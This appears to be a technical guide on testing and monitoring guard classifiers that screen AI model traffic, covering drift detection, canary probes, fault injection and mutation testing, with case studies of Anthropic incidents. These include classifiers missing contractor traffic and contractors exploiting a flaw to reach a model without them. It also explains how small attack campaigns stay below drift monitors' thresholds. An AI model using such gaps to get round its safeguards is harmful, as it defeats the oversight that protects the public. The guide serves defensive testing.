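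Random noise also differs from a real update because it moves each comment's embedding in its own direction, which destroys information. Retraining can move all embeddings in a related way, and a new classifier could still recover the information. The researchers tested one such shift by adding the same vector to every embedding, and report that the ROC-AUC also fell to around 50% at the largest shift. This is hard to explain from their formulas, because adding the same vector changes every score by nearly the same amount and so should barely affect the ranking.

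The researchers say the size of drift in real updates is unknown. The study is therefore good evidence that a classifier can fail while its confidence stays high, but weak evidence about how often ordinary updates cause this. Their advice to retrain the classifier whenever the underlying model is updated is still sensible. A team can detect an update by re-embedding 100 stored texts each day and measuring the angle between each text's old and new vectors, which should stay close to zero while the model is unchanged.

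### Model drift or different traffic

A rise in the block rate may mean that the guard has changed or that customers are sending different requests. Running a fixed set of prompts through the guard distinguishes the two causes, because a change in traffic can't affect the results.

| Scores on fixed prompts | Scores on live traffic | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | The model or its servers changed |
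| Same | Changed | The traffic changed, or the pipeline now sends the guard different text |
| Changed | Same | A model change with little effect on typical requests |
| Same | Same | No large change, though a rare new attack could still get through |

The team should send the fixed prompts directly to the guard model, exactly as stored. If the product team starts adding retrieved documents to the guard's input, the scores on the fixed prompts will stay the same while the live scores change, which suggests that the pipeline caused the change.

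Replaying old traffic shows how much of a change in the block rate comes from the guard model and how much from the traffic. If the block rate rises from 2.1% to 2.9% in a month, the team can send 10,000 stored requests from the previous month through today's guard. A block rate of 2.1% on those requests would mean the rise came from the traffic, 2.9% would mean it came from the model, and 2.5% would mean each accounts for about half.

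Monitoring the live scores alone can't make this distinction, but it can detect a new kind of attack that fixed prompts would miss. Sandoval and Topcu kept a guard's weights fixed and gradually mixed in harmful categories absent from their monitor's training data. The monitor, which reads the guard's internal state, raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category made up 11.5% of traffic, but it also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs without an attack. A plain Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the guard's scores, which doesn't need access to the model's internals, detected all 100 attacks slightly later, at 13.4%, with no false alarms.

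Both figures are more than 100 times the share of harmful requests in the example traffic. A small campaign could therefore continue for a long time without registering on either monitor.

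## Three production failures that testing missed

Anthropic has published accounts of three production failures that its own testing missed. Only one involved a guard, the company's biological-weapons classifiers. The other two involved the models that answer customers' questions and write their code, so they are not evidence of how often guard models fail. But the faults behind them were in request routing, compiled code, conversation handling and prompt text, and a guard pipeline can depend on all four.

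### Classifiers that did not cover contractor traffic

Anthropic runs blocking classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the classifiers did not cover the human feedback platforms, where outside contractors test and rate the company's models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 *Risk Report*.

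The cause was a flag meant only for internal use. According to The Next Web, it switched off logging as well as blocking, so reviewers received no flagged traffic and staff could later search for misuse only in the raw transcripts. Neither that article nor *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary by the blogger thezvi (2026), explains how the company found the gap.

Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors had no screening that could have stopped a would-be weapons builder. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker could probably have got a job at a vendor as a red-teamer, someone paid to try to make a model misbehave.

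In the later review, Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have served peaceful or harmful purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

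The review is weakest on the red-teaming transcripts, where an attacker with a vendor job would probably appear. Such an attacker would be hard to spot because red-teamers ask for dangerous information as part of their work. The 30 transcripts checked, out of 378, showed no misuse, but at 95% confidence up to 34 of the 378 could still be concerning. The counts also exclude anything Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

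Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low". It also now thinks it more likely that there are other gaps of this kind that it doesn't know about. In April 2026, an outside tip revealed a separate failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key that gave them access for about two weeks to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the blocking classifiers.

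Anthropic had tested the classifiers mainly against jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a harmful request past a working guard. thezvi objects to the emphasis on "universal" jailbreaks, and would suspect that anyone who claimed to have beaten the classifiers had gone around them. Jailbreak testing can't detect a missing classifier unless the testers happen to use the path where it is missing.

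### Analysis: what would have exposed the gap

One harmful canary case a day, sent from a contractor's account, would have exposed the gap on the first day, after about 400,000 exchanges (the platforms' daily average) instead of 133 million. This assumes that the platforms were on the list of paths to probe. Comparing request counts with classifier calls would not have needed such a list.

An engineering commentary, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), also recommends regular probes with known violations. It adds that logging should continue whatever the state of the blocking switch. A team can check this before release with a stub that always returns a high score, because the classifier's judgment doesn't matter here. The test needs three cases:

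- an internal account with the flag, which should get an answer and leave a log entry;
- a contractor's account without the flag, which should get a block and leave a log entry;
- a contractor's account with the flag set by mistake, which should get a block, leave a log entry and alert an engineer.

A test that checked only whether the flag let internal requests through would have passed throughout the eleven months.

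The Next Web reports that Anthropic disclosed such failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. Anthropic later announced controls on its employees' agents in response to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, but these controls might not have covered contractors.

### Serving bugs that evaluations missed

In August and early September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse. The models and dates in the table come from InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

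| Bug | What happened | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Some requests went to servers configured for a different input length | Up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31 |
| Corrupted output | A wrong setting on one type of server caused errors while the model generated tokens | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 on August 25–28, Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2 |
| Faulty approximate top-k | A compiler bug produced wrong machine code for an operation that selects likely tokens | Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks |

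A top-k operation finds the *k* most probable next tokens, and the server then samples only from those. An exact search of the whole vocabulary takes time, so some servers use a faster approximate method that should rarely leave out a likely token. The bug made Claude choose poorer tokens more often than it should have.

Users noticed the problems before Anthropic did. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that complaints began in early August but looked like normal variation in user feedback. The company began investigating in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Engineers had identified the causes and deployed mitigations by September 12, more than a month after the first complaints, according to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

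Anthropic explains that its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic*). If a corrupted character breaks a program, for example, the model may use the error message to correct the line and still complete the task. An evaluation that scores only the finished program would record a success. A guard that returns a single token can't correct itself later, so the same kind of fault would damage its verdicts more, but a test would also detect it more easily.

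Averages can hide a routing fault too. Suppose the example guard catches 95% of harmful prompts on the right servers and 85% on the wrong ones. With 16% of requests misrouted, its overall catch rate is 93.4%. Detecting that drop from 95% takes about 1,260 harmful prompts, by the calculation used for pass marks. If the team could send prompts directly to the wrong servers, about 45 would be enough. Logging which server handled each request would also let the team compare the servers afterwards.

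Anthropic also normally releases changes to a small group of users first. As with any canary release, error codes and response times can look normal while the answers get worse. If 5% of users get a new version and a bug affects 1% of their requests, only one request in 2,000 across the whole service is faulty. And if another bug is already active on the old version, engineers are comparing the new version with an already degraded service.

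Overlapping bugs also made diagnosis harder. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and each bug had different symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates, so the complaints didn't point to one cause. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Canary cases avoid that problem because the team wrote the prompts and can read every answer.

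### Analysis: 18 probes in 18 sessions

If a fault affects 16% of requests, the chance that *n* independent probes all miss it is 0.84ⁿ. That is 5.2% for 17 probes and 4.3% for 18, so a team needs 18 for at least a 95% chance of hitting the fault. A round of five would hit it only 58% of the time, even in the worst hour.

The probes would not be independent if they all ran in one session. Kellogg (2025) points out in *Anthropic full postmortem* that the routing was "sticky", so a session sent to the wrong servers kept going there. Eighteen probes in one session therefore amount to a single draw, with an 84% chance of missing the fault. The scheduler has to open a new session for each probe, and should use several accounts in case the router also keeps each account on the same servers.

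A probe can also hit the fault without revealing it. If the wrong server changes the verdict on only one in ten of the probes it handles, 1.6% of all probes show a visible error, and the team needs 186 probes for a 95% chance of seeing one. A team can reduce that number by comparing raw scores, or by using borderline prompts, whose verdicts change more easily. The 16% was also a peak. When the fault affects 1% of requests, the team needs 299 probes for a 95% chance of hitting it at all.

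Other tests would have suited the other two bugs better. Corrupted output is easy to detect in a guard that may answer only "safe" or "unsafe", because the pipeline can count every other answer as an error and raise an alarm when the count rises. For the top-k bug, it would be enough to have an ordinary unit test that runs the approximate and exact operations on the same logits and fails if the most probable token is missing from the approximate result. That test has to use the same chips, compiler and batch sizes as production, because a fault in compiled code may appear only in some combinations of them.

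Top-k faults are serious for a guard because they can change even the clearest verdicts, while rounding differences flip only cases near the threshold. If a label guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 99% and a faulty top-k operation drops that token, the server has to choose another, perhaps "safe". A score guard that computes p(unsafe) directly from the logits would avoid this problem because it doesn't use top-k.

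Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy. It also plans to run quality evaluations in more places, including continuously on production systems, which could have revealed the misrouting. Mike Hearn, a critic quoted by InfoQ, noticed that Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug only prints its results and that the remedies rely on evaluations instead of unit tests. Hearn is right about the top-k bug, because a test can compare the output with an exact answer. But a unit test of the router might have missed the misrouting if the fault depended on the production configuration.

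### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes also affected two related products, but not customers who called the models directly through the API. The post does not give the number of affected users.

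| Change | Dates | Evidence before release |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Evaluations showed slightly worse results and much shorter waits |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | The change passed code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests |
| A prompt line that limited the length of answers | April 16 to April 20 | Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression |

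Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort deliberately, because high effort sometimes made the program appear frozen and the company judged the small loss of quality acceptable. Users disagreed, and although they could change the setting, most kept the default. To set a non-inferiority margin, the company would have had to write down how much quality it was willing to lose, but that wouldn't have shown how much loss its users would accept.

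The change to idle sessions contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. When a user returned after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete old reasoning once to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, it sent the deletion instruction with every later request, which left only the most recent block of reasoning. Claude kept working but gradually lost that record, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also prevented the servers from reusing cached text, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

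Several human and automated reviewers missed the bug, as did the automated tests and employees using the product themselves. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even in the builds meant for the public. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

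The prompt line was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each (ablation) and used a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line. The post doesn't give the number of cases or evaluations, so the drop could be due to chance. The matching result on two models makes that less likely, and removing one line had little downside anyway.

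### Analysis: testing a resumed session and a prompt line

A test with a mock and an artificial clock would have caught the session bug without calling a model:

```
clock.advance(minutes=61)
for text in ["one", "two", "three"]:
    session.send(text)

deletes = [r.deletes_old_reasoning for r in mock_api.requests[-3:]]
assert deletes == [True, False, False]
```

The buggy program would produce three `True` values and fail the test. A test that sent only one message after the break would miss the bug, because deleting the old reasoning at that point is correct. The test should also run with each current experiment switched on and off.

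A guard that checks whole conversations could have a similar bug. If the pipeline drops earlier messages after a break, an attacker can describe a dangerous chemical in one message, wait an hour, and then ask how to make "it" at home. The guard receives only the second message, which looks harmless. The example guard's 2,400 test cases are all single prompts, so they can't reveal this bug. The team also needs some cases with several messages and a break between them.

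A larger test set of the same kind might not have helped with the prompt line. For example, if shortening a policy makes a guard worse only at judging long documents, a test set of short questions will miss the decline, however large the set is.

To address this, Anthropic will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continue the ablations. It has also built tools that make prompt changes easier to review. Changes that might reduce the model's intelligence will get a longer trial period, more evaluations and a gradual release.

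To catch bugs like the one in idle sessions, Anthropic will have more employees use the exact public version of Claude Code and is improving its automated code reviewer. When Anthropic gave the reviewer the relevant code repositories and reran it on the faulty change, the reviewer found the bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one known bug, and the post doesn't report how many false warnings the reviewer gives on sound code. The announced remedies don't include a specific test for resumed sessions.

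Ablation is practical for a guard's policy text. With a policy of 30 lines and 2,400 test cases, removing each line in turn takes 72,000 calls, or ten hours at half a second per call. The team can then compare each verdict with the one under the full policy. However, this method can make two overlapping lines both look useless. If one line forbids phishing and another forbids impersonating banks, the guard may still block a fake bank email after either line is removed. If the team then deletes both, the guard may let the email through, so the team should delete one line at a time and rerun the tests after each deletion.

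## Which failures each method catches and hides

Anthropic's code tests, evaluations and jailbreak tests each missed failures that they could not have detected. The six methods for testing a guard pipeline have similar gaps. In the table, "catches" means that a test fails when the fault is present, and "hides" means that the tests pass anyway. The table applies to a team that runs stubs, recordings, fixed seeds and statistical suites in a test environment, and sends canary cases and change-detection prompts to the live services.

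| Failure class | Stub | Recording | Fixed seed | Statistical pass mark | Canary suite | Change detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fault in the surrounding code | Catches | Only if the real parser and threshold run | Only if the whole pipeline runs | Only if many verdicts change | Only if a clear-cut verdict changes | Hides |
| 2. Wrong handling of errors | Catches | Only if a stored answer is an error | Hides | Only if calls fail during the run | Only if a probe's call fails | Hides |
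| 3. Guard off on one live path | Hides | Hides | Hides | Hides | Only if the path is on the list | Hides |
| 4. Worse policy text | Hides | Only after re-recording, against labels | Only if a case depends on the edited text | Only if enough cases depend on the edited text | Only if a probe depends on the edited text | Hides |
| 5. Model drift | Hides | Only after re-recording | Only if the test calls the provider's model | Only if it runs after the update | Only if the drop is large | Catches |
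| 6. Serving fault | Hides | Hides | Only if the test server matches production | Only if the test server matches production | Only if a probe triggers the fault | Only if a probe triggers the fault |
| 7. More variable verdicts | Hides | Hides | Hides | Only if it repeats cases and counts flips | Only if it keeps each probe's history | Only if it samples each prompt many times |
| 8. Changed traffic | Hides | Hides | Hides | Only if the team adds recent traffic | Only if the team adds new attacks | Only if it also tracks live scores |

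Only three of the 48 cells are marked "catches" without conditions. Two are for stubs, because the test's author can make a stub return any answer or error. Catching faults in the guard's input, though, also requires checking what the stub receives. The third is for the change detector, which catches most provider updates but doesn't show whether they made the guard worse.

### The less obvious cells

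A statistical suite that sends its prompts to a test server can't detect that the guard has been switched off for one partner's traffic. The suite might measure a catch rate of 95% on the test server, where the guard is on. Sending 100 times as many prompts would make that estimate ten times as precise, but it would still apply only to the test server.

A fixed seed hides growing variability because it removes the variation the test needs to measure. In the earlier example, the guard blocks 40 of the 400 harmful prompts only half the time after an update. With one fixed seed per prompt, it blocks about 20 of those 40, and the same 20 the next night. The suite reports about 380 blocks and no flips, as it did before the update.

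Suppose the old version of a guard model always catches the same 380 of 400 harmful prompts, while the new version always catches 360 and has a 50% chance of catching each of the other 40. A single run with random seeds passes, since the average catch rate is still 95%. Even a paired comparison may miss the change. If the 20 prompts that the old version missed are among the 40, the new version catches about 10 of them and misses about 10 that the old one caught, so the differences roughly cancel out. Running the suite twice with different seeds reveals the change, because about 20 of the 400 verdicts differ between the new version's runs, while none differed between the old version's.

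With a strict matching key, replayed tests fail after any edit to the policy, good or bad. To learn the edit's effect, the team has to record new answers and compare them with the correct labels.

A statistical suite often misses faults in error handling because of when the suite runs. The live guard might time out on 1% of calls at midday, while a test server at 3 a.m. has no timeouts. Some suites also leave failed calls out of the average, which hides these faults even when calls do fail.

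No cell in the canary column is marked "hides", because canary cases go through the whole live system. But every cell in that column has a condition, because there are so few canary cases. Most teams therefore also need a statistical suite.

### Breaking the pipeline on purpose

The table is inferred from how the methods work, so a team should check it on its own system by fault injection, which means breaking one thing on purpose and recording which tests fail. The team can do most of this on a staging copy of the pipeline, with the canary scheduler pointed at that copy.

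| Fault to plant | Tests that should fail | Tests that should still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the threshold, so that low scores block | Stubs, replays, statistical suite, canary cases | Change detector |
| Swap in a weaker guard under the same model name | Statistical suite, change detector, and canary cases if the guard is much weaker | Stubs, replays |
| Delete the policy's paragraph on self-harm | Replays (no match), and live suites that include self-harm cases | Stubs, change detector |
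| Switch the guard off on one path | Canary cases on that path | All others |
| Cut every prompt to 500 characters before the guard call | Mocks that check the full prompt, replays of long prompts, and live cases with the harmful part at the end | Stubs, change detector |

A test that passes when it should fail reveals a gap. An unexpected failure is also useful. For instance, if the stub tests fail after the model swap, at least one of them must be calling the live model.

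The team also has to confirm that each fault took effect, for example by reading the prompt that reached the guard. Otherwise a fault that never took effect looks like one the tests missed. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports a similar problem in a script that applied code changes and tested them. The script kept the parts of a change that fitted, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. None of the 25 changes in question applied cleanly.

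Tests should include some planted faults that raise no error. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) describes an injector that replaces a tool's answer with an empty or incomplete one but still returns the usual success code. A team testing a guard model could use the same method to simulate an outage that a provider reports inside a successful response.

To find out how small a fault the suite can detect, the team can plant a mild one, such as code that randomly turns one block in 32 into a pass. A reversed threshold is too severe for this purpose because almost any test of the pipeline will catch it. The mild fault lowers the example guard's catch rate from 95% to 92%, which raises expected misses from 20 to about 32. The suite passes with up to 27 misses, so it should fail about nine times in ten. (The 79% calculated for the pass mark is lower because it also allows for chance in choosing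 the 400 prompts.) If the suite fails only half the time, it is less sensitive than the calculation assumes.

Few teams seem to test with fault injection. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) cites evidence that only 7% to 8% of tests in open-source agent projects cover requirements such as security, performance and resilience, and adds that agent frameworks rarely offer fault injection. Injecting faults is easier in a guard pipeline than in a whole agent, because the guard call is usually a single function that the team can wrap.

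### What mutation testing has found

Software engineers have long used a systematic form of fault injection called mutation testing. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, and runs the test suite on every copy. The mutation score is the share of these "mutants" that make at least one test fail. Chawla and Koul's 192 variants of agent tools were mutants of this kind.

A random system's output can vary between runs, so a different output doesn't prove that a test caught a deliberately introduced fault. Bhardwaj therefore counts a mutant as caught only if the statistical verdict changes, the pass rate changes by a statistically significant and large enough amount, or the distribution of outputs shifts. The proposed mutations for agents include deleting an instruction, swapping in an older model and truncating the input. These closely resemble faults in a guard pipeline.

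The closest published results come from systems of cooperating agents, not guard pipelines. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) studied ten such systems, including an airline assistant in which one agent answers questions and another changes seat bookings. They made 1,084 mutants, for example by removing a handover between agents or lifting a ban on a tool. They compared three small test suites that imitate common testing habits with a full suite that has a test for every agent, tool, handover and ban.

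The small suites caught 71% to 100% of the mutants in which an agent lost a tool it needed, 40% to 56% of those that let an agent make a forbidden tool call, and only 27% to 38% of those in which an agent lost its instructions. Losing a tool makes an ordinary request fail, but lifting a ban leaves every ordinary request working, so a test detects the change only if the agent happens to take the forbidden action. The full suite included an explicit request for each forbidden action and caught all of the forbidden-call mutants.

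Its perfect score is partly a matter of definition, because a mutant counted only if some relevant test could detect it. The small suites were also chosen by simple selection rules, not written by developers. The lowest scores, 19% to 28%, came from deleting the record of a ban. Under the paper's definitions, the agent still couldn't use the tool after that deletion, so these scores are weak evidence about forbidden actions.

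The finding on lifted bans probably applies to guards too. If someone switches a guard off, customers' ordinary requests work as well as before, perhaps slightly faster. Only a test that sends something harmful along that path will fail.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each test three times and counted a mutant as caught if at least two runs differed from the original's usual behaviour. This rule reduces false catches but doesn't eliminate them. If an agent with no planted fault behaves unusually in 20% of runs, at least two of three runs will differ by chance about 10% of the time. With ten tests, the chance of at least one false catch is about two in three. A guard team should therefore include a control with no planted fault and run it as often as it runs each planted fault.

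For the example guard, three of the faults (the weaker model, the deleted paragraph and the truncated prompts) each need a full run of 2,400 live calls. With one control run, the total is 9,600 calls, or 80 minutes at half a second each. The other two faults need few live calls, because the team can reverse the threshold on stored scores and test one path with a handful of probes. A team could repeat the exercise every few months and after any large change to the tests.

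### Faults in the tests themselves

Test code can also fail in ways that look like success. A common example in Python is a check that every harmful prompt gets a block:

```
verdicts = []    # the results file failed to load
all(v == "block" for v in verdicts)    # True
```

The result is `True` because the empty list contains no verdict other than "block". The example guard's pass mark has the same weakness. It allows up to 27 misses, so a suite that crashes before the first prompt passes with none.

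Khurdi searched for such faults in the code that measured damage by AI agents. Khurdi read 22 files and listed 76 places where the code handles errors or falls back on default values. In 41 of them the error appeared in the results or stopped the program, but 24 were silent. Four places had not yet affected any result but could have after a later mistake, and Khurdi added a check to each. The table applies the same checks to a guard suite.

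| Fault in the agent tests | Check that Khurdi added | Equivalent for the example guard |
|---|---|---|
| A misspelled server name silently drops a checker, which can turn a fail into a pass | Every name must exist in the configuration | An unknown checker or policy name stops the run |
| Some runs are missing | The number of runs must be exactly right | The suite must have exactly 2,400 verdicts |
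| An empty list of runs counts as an agent that stalled harmlessly | An empty list raises an error | An empty results file counts as a failure |
| The list of tools fails to load, so the agent does nothing and looks safe | The list must contain at least one tool | The policy text and the list of paths must not be empty |

Khurdi's audit also covered a fault that had already occurred, in which the harness (the software that runs the tests) repeated the whole run after any error, up to five times with a new seed, and kept only the last result. In a guard suite, this would hide timeouts. The database tool also returned only the first 100 rows by default. A canary checker that read its log entries through such a tool could report existing entries as missing, or overlook errors beyond the first 100 rows.

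Some harness faults produce believable scores. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* reports that an audit of its own code found meaningless zeros being averaged into a video model's scores. Fixing this moved accuracy only from 48.3% to 48.5%, but changed the results of 11 of the 506 tests. Eight of the 11 switched between right under every setting and wrong under every setting. The paper recommends treating the harness as part of the system under test and giving each version its own identifier. Otherwise, a team comparing two guards may be measuring a change in its own scoring code.

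A score that never changes is also suspicious. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a release check for a multi-agent marketing assistant. The check ran 38 times in four weeks, and its safety score depended only on which set of tests ran. It was 97% in all nine runs of the 59-test set, 98% in all four runs of the 88-test set and 96% in all eight runs of the 106-test set. The assistant's safety may really have been that stable across some 20 releases, or the score may not have responded to the software at all, and planting a fault would have shown which.

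Running the suite against three fake guards each day checks the harness and takes little compute, because none of them calls a model. The first allows every request, so the suite must report 400 misses and fail. The second blocks every request, so the suite must report 2,000 false alarms and fail. The third returns the correct label for each case, so the suite must pass.

Fake guards reveal a broken harness, but finding gaps in the test cases requires introducing more specific faults. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports that a suite of coding tests caught 15 of 16 deliberately broken programs. It missed a program that wrongly reordered the user's list, because the only test for that fault used a list already in order. A guard suite made up of short prompts would similarly miss truncation, because no prompt would be long enough to be cut off.

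If a language model judges the results, the team also has to check what the judge receives. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) reports that, in a test with a planted fault, both checkers under study accepted an unmatched tool result. A guard team could give its judge a blocked request with the verdict missing and require an error.

### A schedule for the example guard

The six methods differ greatly in how long they take to run, so a team can run the fast ones constantly and the slow ones less often. The schedule below assumes a hosted guard, ten traffic paths and half a second per call.

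| When | What runs | Guard calls | Response to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every commit | Stubs, replays, threshold tests on stored scores, fake guards | 0 | Block the merge |
| Every merge | A contract test, a sequential test on harmful prompts, 100 harmless prompts | About 240 | Hold the release and run the full suite |
| Every night | All 2,400 cases on the old and new versions, plus ten runs of the 100 cases nearest the threshold | 5,800 | Block the release, or roll back if the new version is already live |
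| Every hour | Five harmful and two harmless canary cases on each path | 90 | Restore the last working settings or close the path |
| Every hour | A change detector that uses border inputs | 15 | Rerun all labelled cases |
| After a change alarm | All 2,400 cases, compared with stored verdicts | 2,400 | Roll back or switch to a backup guard if the verdicts got worse |

The merge check takes two minutes and makes 20 contract calls, about 120 calls for the sequential test, and 100 for the harmless prompts. It also fails if the guard blocks more than six of the harmless prompts. A healthy guard almost never blocks that many, but one with a 10% false alarm rate does 88% of the time. Each harmless canary case needs two guard calls because it goes through both the input and the output check.

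With ten merges a day, the schedule takes about 10,700 guard calls. The input check alone takes a million calls for a million customer requests, so testing adds about 1%. The team can save the nightly answers as new recordings, so it doesn't need a separate recording job.

Commit tests can block a merge automatically because they are deterministic, so a failure means something in the code or the tests changed. A failed merge check is less conclusive because its sequential test fails a healthy guard 5% of the time, or about once every two days at ten merges a day. It should therefore trigger the full suite, which takes 40 minutes for both versions.

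The team also needs a rule for inconclusive results. Bhardwaj's three outcomes are deploy, block and, for inconclusive results, manual review. The test runner gives inconclusive results their own exit code. A team can configure that code to count as only a warning, but a guard team should not.

Maiorano runs a check with similar outcomes after every merge. It promotes a build that meets all five targets, rejects one if any score falls below 70% of its target, and otherwise holds the build for review. The median run took just under seven minutes, and each extra test added about six seconds. The check rejected two builds, both because only half of the answers that needed a source had one. Ordinary code tests would have passed both builds, but the rejections are limited evidence that the check works, because the check itself defined which builds were bad. Removing the safety score would not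 have changed any of the 38 decisions, so the study can't show how well such a check catches a failing guard.

A canary failure on one path usually means a wrong setting, which an engineer can correct within minutes. After a change alarm, the team should wait for the results on the labelled cases before acting. If those results show a real loss and the provider has withdrawn the old version, the team needs an already-tested second guard or a stricter threshold to apply in the meantime.

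This schedule does not detect new kinds of attack by itself, so the team also has to label some recent traffic, perhaps once a month, and add it to the 2,400 cases.

### Release speed against detection

The merge check is fast partly because it lets some regressions through. By Wald's formulas, it has about a 40% chance of passing a guard whose catch rate has fallen to 92%. If such a change goes live at noon, the guard misses about 15 extra harmful requests before the nightly run starts at midnight. Running the full comparison before every merge would prevent most of these extra misses, but ten merges in a row would take nearly seven hours.

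Slow tests can also reduce protection by delaying releases that repair the guard. If the guard is failing open, waiting 40 minutes for the full suite lets through about 27 harmful requests that a working guard would have stopped. An urgent repair should go live after the commit tests and the merge check, with the full suite running afterwards.

For other changes, the team can base the wait before release on the type of change. A new model, policy text or threshold can affect any verdict, so it should wait for the full suite. A change to the logging code can go live after the merge check. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* suggests a similar split for video models, with a small suite after every serving change and the full benchmark for scheduled releases.

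A team with a small, self-hosted guard can use fewer layers. No provider can replace its model, so instead of running the change detector, the team can check a hash of the weights file whenever the server starts. Calls are also faster. At 50 milliseconds each, the nightly run's 5,800 calls take less than five minutes, so the team can make them all at every merge and drop both the short merge check and the nightly run.

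A team that hosts its own guard should keep the commit tests and the canary suite, because a bad parser or a wrong setting can disable it just as easily. With one traffic path, the canary suite needs only nine guard calls an hour. The team should also run the full suite on the production hardware after every new driver, chip or compression setting, because nobody else will test that combination.
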